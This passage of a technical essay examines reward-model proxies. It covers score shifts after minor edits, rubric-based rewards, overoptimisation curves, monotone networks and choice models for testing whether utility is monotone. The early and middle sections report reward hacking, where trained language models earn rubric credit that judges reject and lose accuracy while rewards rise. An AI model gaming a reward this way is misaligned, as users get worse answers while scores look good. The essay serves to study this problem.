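The penalty reduced the accuracy lost to editing in all four groups, even though training used only paraphrases and most of the edits were of other kinds. It also reduced accuracy on the original text. On safety questions this reduction was larger than the benefit, so the penalised model was less accurate even after editing. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also reports large drops after minor edits, using the same benchmark on reward models built from other networks.

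Some of these edits change the attributes. A typo makes an answer slightly worse, and one edit to computer code labels every line of the correct program "bad". Wu and colleagues therefore mostly checked whether the better answer still scored higher after both answers were edited in the same way. This is fair to the reward model, but it misses changes in score that leave the ranking intact. They found that such changes could be large too. A language model in training can exploit them, because training rewards whichever phrasing scores highest.

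The Bradley-Terry formula depends on differences in score, so these changes can be measured against the usual lead of better answers over worse ones. Suppose that lead is 2 points and a paraphrase moves the score by 1.5. The change in wording then affects the score three-quarters as much as the usual difference in quality does. Reporting the typical and largest changes as fractions of the lead lets readers compare reward models.

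### Rubrics turn gradual gains into steps

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted items written for each prompt. A language model acts as the verifier and answers yes or no to each item. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied, the reward is

(weight of desired items met + weight of undesirable items avoided) / total weight.

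Suppose a medical rubric has three items: naming the right drug (weight 5), listing at least three side effects (weight 3), and advising a visit to a doctor (weight 2). An answer that names the drug and two side effects scores 0.5. A third side effect raises the score to 0.8, and a fourth adds nothing. The reward is weakly increasing in the number of side effects, but it jumps at the third and reaches a satiation point there, even though each side effect probably helps the reader about as much as the one before.

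Adding up weights also means that no item has absolute priority. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) define an essential item as one whose omission invalidates the response. But in the weighted sum above, an answer that names the wrong drug can still earn 0.5 from the other two items, as much as an answer that names the right drug and fails the other two.

Scoring each item as yes or no discards much of the information in the verifier's output. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared yes-or-no scores with a continuous score, the log-probability the verifier assigns to yes minus the log-probability it assigns to no, in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They counted a group of answers as correctly ranked only if every answer that met more items received a strictly higher reward than every answer that met fewer. On one data set, a 7-billion-parameter verifier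 ranked 75% of groups correctly with continuous scores but only 31% with yes-or-no scores, which produce many ties. On a harder data set, the figures were 15% and 2%.

Continuous scores measure the verifier's confidence that an answer meets an item, not how well the answer meets it. They also make the weights misleading. Suppose the verifier's average score for one item is 12 when an answer meets it and −8 when it does not, while for another item the averages are 3 and −2. With equal weights, the first item counts four times as much, because the difference between its averages, or its gain, is 20 and the other's is 5. Fan and colleagues found that gains vary widely in real rubrics. Meeting an item with a positive weight raises the reward only if the item's gain is positive, and even then only on average.

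Equalising the gains reduced the share of correctly ranked groups from 75% to 70%, partly because it magnifies the noise in items with small gains. Fan and colleagues instead clip the scores so that no single item can add more than a set amount to the difference between two answers. Clipping improved every ranking measure they used. In effect, it limits how steeply the reward can change when one item changes.

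### What happens when training maximises the score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can safely push a reward model. Human judgement would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxies on its judgements. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed the curve

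R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for each proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. With reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d. Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies rewards that combine several component models. It finds that each component tracks quality only up to some level, and that raising it further makes the answers worse. The paper's training method adjusts the weights so that no component exceeds its useful level.

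The experiments do not show that people can have too much of any attribute, even though these levels resemble ideal points. In the two-attribute world, where more x is always better, true utility x + y also rises as the robot maximises x, then falls because the robot gives up y. The levels that Moskovitz and colleagues found also shifted with the correlation between the components, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ideal point for each component. To test whether x itself becomes harmful, an analyst has to raise x while holding everything else fixed, as the edited-answer tests do.

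Over-optimisation has persisted with newer rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science rubrics and checked the results with three stronger AI judges. With a weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply, but the judges' reward rose much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers also examined the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit. In medicine, the share of these items that all three judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

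The strong verifier did not make up for what the rubrics left out. On medical questions, judges using the rubric favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it favoured the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving something out. The theorems about incomplete proxies predict this pattern, though none of the attributes that fell reached a lower bound. The evidence is limited because the judges were AI models, each set-up had a single training run, and the link to the rubrics' weights is a correlation.

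Correcting a reward model for one attribute can shift the problem to another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against a leading reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither of these side effects appeared without the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure based only on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, because training leads the language model to produce different answers. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to tell which it was. They recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence and agreement again. The invented test with a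 rate of 85% has the same limitation, so the analyst should repeat it on answers from the trained model, since training may have favoured the kinds of answer in the remaining 15%.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful. Finding it during training may be easier. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the language model was to produce a given answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference closely followed the reward from the stronger judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of that reward's peak in all four main runs. But those judges used the same rubric, so the difference cannot be used to detect harm to anything the rubric omits.

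### Networks built to be monotone

A designer can build monotonicity into the model instead of testing for it. The easiest way is to allow only non-negative weights and use functions between the layers that never decrease, so that raising an input never lowers the output. Adding a tiny positive multiple of each input to the output then makes the model strictly increasing. Since this works whatever the data, we can learn little about the data from strictness alone.

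Restricting a network to non-negative weights can reduce accuracy even when the true function is monotone. Most networks use the function max(0, x) between layers. With non-negative weights, such a network can only curve upwards, so it cannot represent diminishing returns. Suppose the true values at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 of an attribute are 0, 4, 6 and 7. The network's best fit is the straight line 0.8 + 2.3x, which is off by 0.6 to 0.9 at every level.

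Joseph Sill's *Monotonic Networks* (1997) avoids this limitation by taking maximums and minimums of linear functions with positive weights. In the example, min(4x, 2x + 2, x + 4) fits all four values exactly and is strictly increasing. Sill showed that such networks can approximate any continuous increasing function on a bounded region. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Liu and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks with a penalty for decreasing, then verified mathematically that the result was monotone. They reported that this was more accurate than using non-negative weights.

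If the design is flexible enough, the monotonicity constraint reduces accuracy only when the preferences in the data are not monotone. For example, if people like the third level of sweetness best, every monotone network, however large, will be wrong about the third level, the fourth or both. A designer can measure the loss by training the same network with and without the constraint and comparing the two versions' accuracy on new judgements. If the unconstrained network is clearly more accurate, people's preferences are probably not monotone in the attributes as defined.

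For text, the guarantee again covers only the step from attribute scores to the final reward. It also does not make the reward safe, because Theorem 1 applies to strictly increasing proxies. With a satiated proxy, the optimiser can at least stop.

### Utilities fitted to a language model's own choices

A trained language model may also have consistent preferences of its own, which need not match the reward model's scores. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in text, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They fitted a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley-Terry that gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is then

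Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choices of larger models were more consistent and fitted such utilities better.

The fitted model gives each outcome a separate utility, so it does not assume that more is better. But to compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves of the form a ln N + b, where N is the quantity. Such a curve is continuous and, if a is positive, strictly increasing. The exchange rates they derived from these curves, including rates between lives in different countries, therefore cannot be evidence for either property. An analyst can at least test monotonicity with the separate utilities, by checking whether the utility of saving 100 lives exceeds that of saving 10, and likewise for other quantities.

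Later work gives reason for caution about such surveys. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that language models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed considerably with the format of the questions. Forced choices also hide indifference and an inability to compare, as they do in surveys of people. A careful survey would offer "equally good" and "cannot compare" as answers, reverse the order of the options, reword the questions, and check whether the fitted utilities stay the same.

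## Replacing the assumption with a fitted choice model

Reviewer 2 wanted Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to justify their assumption that utility is continuous and strictly increasing by using an existing model of human choice, such as a discrete choice or quantal response model. In such models, the analyst picks a formula for utility and estimates its coefficients from people's choices. Some formulas guarantee both properties whatever people choose, so the estimates cannot count as evidence for either. With other formulas, the data can contradict the assumption.

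A formula also makes it possible to specify utility for millions of states, which the reviewer doubted anyone could do. For a world with four attributes, the formula may need only four coefficients.

### Linear and logarithmic utility

The simplest discrete choice model makes utility a weighted sum of the attributes,

V = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ,

and gives option i the logit probability

P(i) = e^V(i) / Σⱼ e^V(j),

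where the sum covers all the options on offer.

As in the simplest reward models, V is continuous by construction, and the estimated sign of each β determines whether more of that attribute is better. The direction of the effect has to be the same at every level of the attribute, even if people's utility peaks in the middle of the range.

The tutorial *The random parameters (or mixed) logit model* fits a linear utility to people's choices between train journeys. All the coefficients have the expected sign. Dividing them by the price coefficient gives a value of about 26 euros for an hour less on the train, 5 euros for one change fewer and 14 euros for a more comfortable class. These estimates support the claim that people prefer shorter journeys on average, but they don't test whether people stop caring once a journey is short enough, because a linear utility gives every minute the same value.

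If β ln x replaces βx and β is positive, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Utility still strictly increases with x and is continuous for x above zero. But it falls without limit as x approaches zero, so the formula implies that losing the last of an attribute is infinitely bad, even if nobody in the survey considered such a loss.

The curvature of utility also matters when changes are large. In *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, Hess (2026) gives an example in which utility depends on the logarithm of travel cost. A traveller whose trip costs 10 would pay 0.2 per minute for a very small time saving. Multiplying that rate by 30 gives a value of 6 for saving half an hour, but the fitted formula gives 8.2. A strong optimiser makes large changes, so the analyst should compare utility before and after the change instead of multiplying the current slope by the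 size of the change.

### Coefficients that vary across people

A mixed logit model gives each person their own coefficients and averages the logit probability over a distribution f:

P(i) = ∫ P(i | β) f(β) dβ.

With a linear formula, each person's utility is still continuous. The analyst usually chooses the type of distribution and estimates only its mean and spread. That choice can determine whether utility is monotonic before the analyst has any data. Suppose the coefficient on some attribute has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The table also includes a normal distribution with every negative value replaced by zero.

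| Distribution | Prefer less | Indifferent | Prefer more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% | 0% | 84% |
| Normal, negative values set to zero | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Lognormal | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A lognormal variable is always positive, so the last row would show 100% for any mean and spread. An analyst who reports that everyone in the fitted model prefers more of the attribute is only restating the choice of distribution.

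Modellers commonly do this for prices. According to *logitr* (2022), which describes software for fitting these models, they may force the price coefficient to have one sign because most people prefer lower prices. The model then assumes that everyone does. Training slides in Choice Modelling Academy's *Mixed Logit* (2025) use a lognormal distribution to impose the same kind of restriction on waiting time and cost.

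A normal distribution lets the data influence a coefficient's sign. In the teaching exercise *Exercise 3*, the estimated mean for long-term contracts is 0.57 standard deviations below zero, which implies that about 70% of customers dislike them. But a normal distribution always puts some people on each side of zero. If the true coefficients were lognormal with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, a normal distribution with the same values would wrongly imply that 16% of people prefer less.

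A latent class model avoids both problems. It divides people into a few groups and estimates separate coefficients for each group, and these coefficients can be positive, negative or zero. Hess mentions models in which one group ignores cost. If a group's coefficient on an attribute is clearly negative, that group's utility is neither strictly nor weakly increasing in the attribute, and this result doesn't come from the choice of distribution.

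### Cut-offs

Some people set limits on what they will accept. Swait (2001), in *A non-compensatory choice model incorporating attribute cutoffs*, argued that these limits may be soft, so that people accept an option that breaks one if it is good enough in other ways. For an attribute x with a lowest acceptable level a, the utility term is

βx − ω × max(0, a − x),

where ω is the penalty for each unit below the limit.

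This function is continuous, with a bend at a. It is strictly increasing if β is positive and ω is not negative. If β is zero and ω is positive, utility rises up to a and is flat above it, so a is a satiation point.

In other versions, utility jumps because analysts can subtract a fixed penalty as soon as x falls below a, however small the shortfall. In the strict models that *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics* (2017) describes, breaking a limit can lower utility to minus infinity, which rules out the option. In *A semi-compensatory discrete choice model with explicit attribute thresholds of perception* (Cantillo and Ortúzar, 2005), people also reject any option that crosses a threshold. The analyst therefore decides whether utility is continuous by choosing the form of the penalty, and the data determine at most its size.

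In *Mode choice models with attribute cutoffs analysis*, Marcucci and Scaccia estimated fixed penalties for 51 manufacturers in the Marche region of Italy. Each company first named the levels of service it would find unacceptable, then made 15 choices among two alternative freight services and its current one. The table shows the estimates with standard errors in brackets. The slopes are per day for duration and per 100 percentage points for the other attributes.

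| Attribute | Slope without cut-offs | Slope with cut-offs | Jump at the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −9.78 (0.90) | −5.79 (1.27) | −1.69 (0.36) |
| Duration | −0.27 (0.09) | 0.09 (0.13) | −0.98 (0.24) |
| Punctuality | 2.09 (0.56) | 0.51 (0.90) | −0.65 (0.26) |
| Damage | −14.11 (1.38) | −9.04 (1.93) | −0.87 (0.25) |

In the model without cut-offs, companies appear to value every day saved. Once cut-offs are added, a faster service has no detectable value as long as the duration is acceptable, but an unacceptable duration lowers utility by almost 1. Punctuality shows the same pattern. The cut-offs improved the fit far more than chance would explain, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 65 against a 5% threshold of about 11.

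The linear model had hidden what may be a satiation point. The evidence for one is inconclusive, since the 95% interval for the duration slope (−0.16 to 0.34) is consistent with a modest benefit from speed. The estimates do not demonstrate a true jump either, because the model assumed one and the durations offered differed by at least half a day. The standard errors may also be too small, since the model treats each company's 15 answers as independent.

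Relying on people to report their own limits can also bias the estimated penalties for breaking them, because the same factors may drive both the stated limits and the choices. Ding, Veeman and Adamowicz (2010), in *The Influence of Attribute Cutoffs on Consumers’ Choices of a Functional Food*, found some evidence of this when they surveyed 1,009 Canadians about canola oils that differed in price, origin, omega-3 content and genetic modification. In their model, options that broke a person's stated limits lost utility, but people could still choose them. Truong, Adamowicz and Boxall (2015), in *Modeling non-compensatory preferences in environmental valuation*, avoid this problem by estimating the limits from the choices themselves.

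*A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (Dubey, Cats and colleagues, 2021) also estimates the limits, but its utility formula is monotone by construction. The formula uses a Choquet integral, a generalised weighted average that can give two attributes together more weight than the sum of their separate weights. The analyst specifies beforehand which direction is better for each attribute, so the fit cannot show that people prefer the other direction. The model also rescales each attribute to the range of the available options, so adding an option can change the utility of the others. To use the model in a theorem about states of the world, an analyst would have to fix those ranges in advance.

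### Gains and losses from a reference point

In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point r, often what they have now. A simple version of their value function is

v(x) = x − r if x is at least r, and λ(x − r) if x is below r.

Losses count λ times as much as equal gains. For a fixed r, the function is continuous by construction and strictly increasing if λ is positive. It has a bend at r whenever λ differs from 1, which conflicts with Theorem 3's assumption that utility is twice differentiable.

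Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% interval of 1.820 to 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25 and two smaller meta-analyses with values between 1.31 and 1.73. All of these values are positive, so loss aversion is consistent with monotonicity. But the reference point r can move. If people get used to a new state, they may rank the same two states differently, in which case a single fixed utility function no longer describes them.

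### Ideal points

An ideal-point model makes utility fall with distance from a preferred level m:

V = −w(x − m)².

This function is continuous by construction. With w positive, it rises below m and falls above it, so the fitted function is strictly increasing over the feasible states only if the estimate of m is at or above the highest feasible level of x. Redmond and Mokhtarian reported a value of this kind, an ideal commute of about 16 minutes, but they got it by asking people directly, not by fitting a choice model.

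Multiplying out the square gives V = bx − wx² plus a constant, with b = 2wm. An analyst can estimate b and w from choices and calculate m = b/(2w). The estimate of m may be imprecise even when b and w are well estimated. If b is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, w is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.03, and the errors are uncorrelated, then m is 4 with a standard error of 1.3. The 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5. If the highest feasible level is 5, the analyst cannot tell from the survey whether more is always better.

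### Quantal response

In the usual quantal response model, the probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = e^θU(a) / Σⱼ e^θU(j),

where θ measures how reliably people pick the better action. At θ = 0 they choose at random, and as θ grows they almost always choose the best. For one person choosing alone, this is the logit model again. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea to games, where each player also allows for the other players' mistakes.

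θ does not affect whether U is continuous or increasing. Doubling every utility and halving θ leaves all the probabilities the same. Any claim about the shape of utility has to come from the formula for U, which the analyst must supply separately.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the equilibrium model can fit any pattern of behaviour in any such game. A good fit alone is therefore not evidence for any claim about utility. Adding a specific formula for U makes the model more informative. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, allowed for risk aversion and obtained estimates that were stable across games and close to those from auctions and lottery choices. Those estimates describe the curvature of utility and don't test whether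 utility increases with payoff.

Only one of Reviewer 2's two suggestions, a discrete choice model with a flexible formula, could have justified the assumption, because it can test the shape of utility. The other, a quantal response model, does not determine that shape.

### The verdict under each formula

The formulas lead to different conclusions in Neth's two-attribute world, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20 and neither attribute can fall below 0. The world starts at (3, 3), and the robot maximises x. By Theorem 1, the world ends at about (4.25, 0) whatever the human wants, so only each utility function's values at the start and end points matter.

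| True utility | At (3, 3) | At (4.25, 0) | Human ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 6 | 4.25 | Worse off |
| x + min(y, 1), so y is satiated at 1 | 4 | 4.25 | Better off |
| x + y, minus 10 if y is below 1 | 6 | −5.75 | Worse off |
| y − (x − 2)², so x has an ideal point at 2 | 2 | −5.1 | Worse off |
| Gains and losses from (3, 3), with λ = 1.955 | 0 | −4.6 | Worse off |

Utility is not strictly increasing in the second and fourth rows, with opposite effects. Satiation makes the robot harmless because the human has little use for the beauty the robot destroys. The ideal point makes the robot more harmful because the robot pushes x far past the level the human likes. Even without scarcity, if x could rise to 4.25 while y stayed at 3, utility would fall from 2 to about −2.1.

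The third row is the same whether the penalty is a jump or a ramp. A ramp that subtracts 10 for each unit of y below 1 also gives −5.75 at the end, because y is then 0. The two penalties differ only when y is between 0 and 1. At y = 0.9, for example, the jump subtracts the full 10 and the ramp subtracts 1.

If people become satiated in y at a level t, true utility is x + min(y, t), and whether the robot harms the human depends on t. For t up to 3, utility starts at 3 + t and ends at about 4.25, so the human loses only if t is greater than about 1.25. An analyst should therefore estimate t and report its standard error. An estimate of 1.6 with a standard error of 0.3 has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.2, which includes values on both sides of 1.25, so it doesn't settle whether the robot is harmful. With a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from 1.4 to 1.8, and the robot is harmful. Showing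 that people become satiated at some level would not be enough to show that the robot is harmless.

The freight companies suggest a related case, in which people care only whether y is acceptable. If utility equals x, less a penalty that applies only when y is below 1, the human loses only if the penalty is greater than 1.25.

Whenever utility is a sum u(x) + v(y), the human is worse off exactly when

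v(3) − v(0) > u(4.25) − u(3).

Researchers can ask people directly whether they would give up three units of y for 1.25 more units of x. The answers are relevant to the verdict even if utility isn't smooth or monotone in between.

Reference-dependent people starting at (3, 3) would refuse the change to (4.25, 0) for any λ above 0.42. But if they got used to (4.25, 0) and judged a return to (3, 3) from there, they would gain 3 units of y and lose 1.25 of x, a net change of 3 − 1.25λ. At λ = 1.955 this is about 0.56, so they would still want to go back. With λ above 2.40, they would refuse to go back even though they would also have refused the original change, and the designer would have to decide which reference point should count.

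When people differ, the distribution of coefficients can also change the verdict. Suppose each person values x at 1 per unit and y at w per unit, where w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, as before. A person is worse off if their w is above about 0.42. A normal distribution implies that the robot harms 57% of people, while a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation implies 42%. Under the lognormal distribution, no one dislikes y, but fewer people value it enough to be worse off overall.

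If people also differ in how much they value x, the share depends on whether those who care more about x tend to care more about y. Hess warns that it is not neutral to assume there is no such link.

### A procedure

An analyst who wants to replace the assumption in a particular case can proceed as follows.

1. Find the state in which the robot ends up by maximising the proxy within the constraint and the lower bounds.
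2. List the attributes and choose utility formulas that allow the disputed shapes. A cut-off term allows satiation, a quadratic term allows an ideal point and a fixed penalty allows a jump. Leave the signs of the coefficients free.
3. Design choices that reach as close to the robot's final state as people can sensibly judge. Include pairs of options that differ in one attribute, and let people answer "equally good".
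4. Fit the model with and without monotonicity, and compare the fits. If coefficients vary across people, try several distributions.
5. Calculate true utility at the start minus true utility at the end, with a confidence interval.
6. Find the parameter value at which this difference is zero, and check whether the interval for that parameter excludes it.
7. Repeat the calculation with other formulas that fit about as well, and report any that reverse the verdict.

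Suppose a linear model fitted to the survey data gives a coefficient of 1 on x and 0.6 on y, each with a standard error of 0.1 and with uncorrelated errors. Both are clearly positive, so the data support monotonicity on average (more of each is better). The robot is harmful only if the ratio of y's coefficient to x's exceeds about 0.42. The estimated ratio is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.12, so its 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.83. Because that interval includes 0.42, the data don't settle whether the robot is harmful.

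Using a ratio also avoids the problem that logit models identify utility only up to its scale. Analysts can estimate the ratio directly or calculate it afterwards. Hess confirms that both methods give the same value and the same standard error when the coefficients don't vary randomly across people.

### Beyond the range of the data

The main weakness of this approach is that people's choices come from ordinary states, while a strong optimiser goes to extreme ones. The fitted formula then has to supply values that nobody observed. Suppose a survey covers levels of y from 2 to 4 and finds that a unit of y is worth about 0.4 units of x around y = 3. Three formulas for the value of y match this slope at y = 3:

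| Value of y | Chance of choosing y = 3 over y = 2 | Loss when y falls from 3 to 0 | Human ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4y | 60% | 1.2 | Slightly better off |
| 1.6 ln(1 + y) | 61% | 2.2 | Worse off |
| 1.2 ln y | 62% | Infinite | Infinitely worse off |

The percentages assume that x has a coefficient of 1 and that the two options differ only in y. Telling 60% from 62% would take several thousand answers to that question, but the conclusions from the different formulas range from a small gain to an infinite loss. A standard error calculated within one formula does not include uncertainty about which formula to use, so the analyst has to try several formulas.

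Hess describes a milder form of the problem. When cost enters as a logarithm, the estimated value of travel time can refer to a trip that costs one unit of currency, which may be cheaper than any trip in the data. Hess rewrites the formula so that the estimate refers to a typical cost instead. This makes the estimate easier to interpret but does not help an analyst who needs to know utility at the lower bound.

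Weak monotonicity can make up for some of the missing data. Suppose true utility is x + y and the survey covers x up to 4.25 and y down to 1.5. The survey can then show that people prefer (3, 3), with a utility of 6, to (4.25, 1.5), with a utility of 5.75. The second state is infeasible, but the analyst can still ask people about it. If losing more beauty never makes things better, then (4.25, 0) must also be worse than (3, 3), so the analyst doesn't need a formula for y below 1.5 to compare them. This reasoning brings back part of the disputed assumption, but only in its weaker form and only where there are no data.

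The designer can also keep the robot within the range of the data. If y may not fall below 1.5, the robot ends at about (4.10, 1.5), where true utility is 5.6. The human still loses, but by 0.4 instead of 1.75, and the survey covers the final state. But enforcing this limit requires measuring y while the robot runs, and the designer may have left y out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

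Giving the robot the fitted utility as its new goal would make extrapolation more dangerous, because the robot would seek out states that the fitted utility overvalues. Language models trained with a reward model do the same when they learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

### A general theorem or a checkable one

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers every continuous, strictly increasing proxy that omits at least one attribute, but it depends on a premise that no survey can test, because it concerns states arbitrarily far from the current one. The satiation result for the two-attribute world covers only one constraint, one starting point and one proxy, but anyone can check it, and it shows that researchers need to find out whether t is above 1.25.

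The narrower setup Reviewer 1 wanted, linear utility with positive weights, would not have answered Reviewer 2's objection, because it excludes satiation and ideal points just as the original assumption does.

A fitted model includes only the attributes the analyst listed, so it can miss harm done through an attribute nobody thought of. The heart patients' choices seem to have depended on an unlisted attribute. Theorem 1 has the advantage of applying to overlooked attributes as well as known ones, provided that lowering them frees something the robot can use.

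Reviewer 3 objects that a designer who has true utility needs no proxy. That objection is weaker here, because an attribute can be measurable in a single survey but too expensive to track every day. A platform might interview a few thousand users about community well-being once a year while its ranking system relies on clicks. The platform can then use the fitted model to determine how far the system may safely push clicks, though the model cannot replace clicks as the daily target.

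The narrow result is more useful for a decision about a particular system because its premises can turn out to be false. A general theorem is more appropriate for a warning about goals that leave out something unknown, as long as it assumes only what its proof needs. Authors can also combine the two by proving a result for a whole family of utility functions and stating the parameter value at which harm begins. In the two-attribute world, for any start (x₀, y₀) with y₀ ≥ t, a robot that maximises x leaves a human with utility x + min(y, t) worse off exactly when t > log₂ 19 − x₀.
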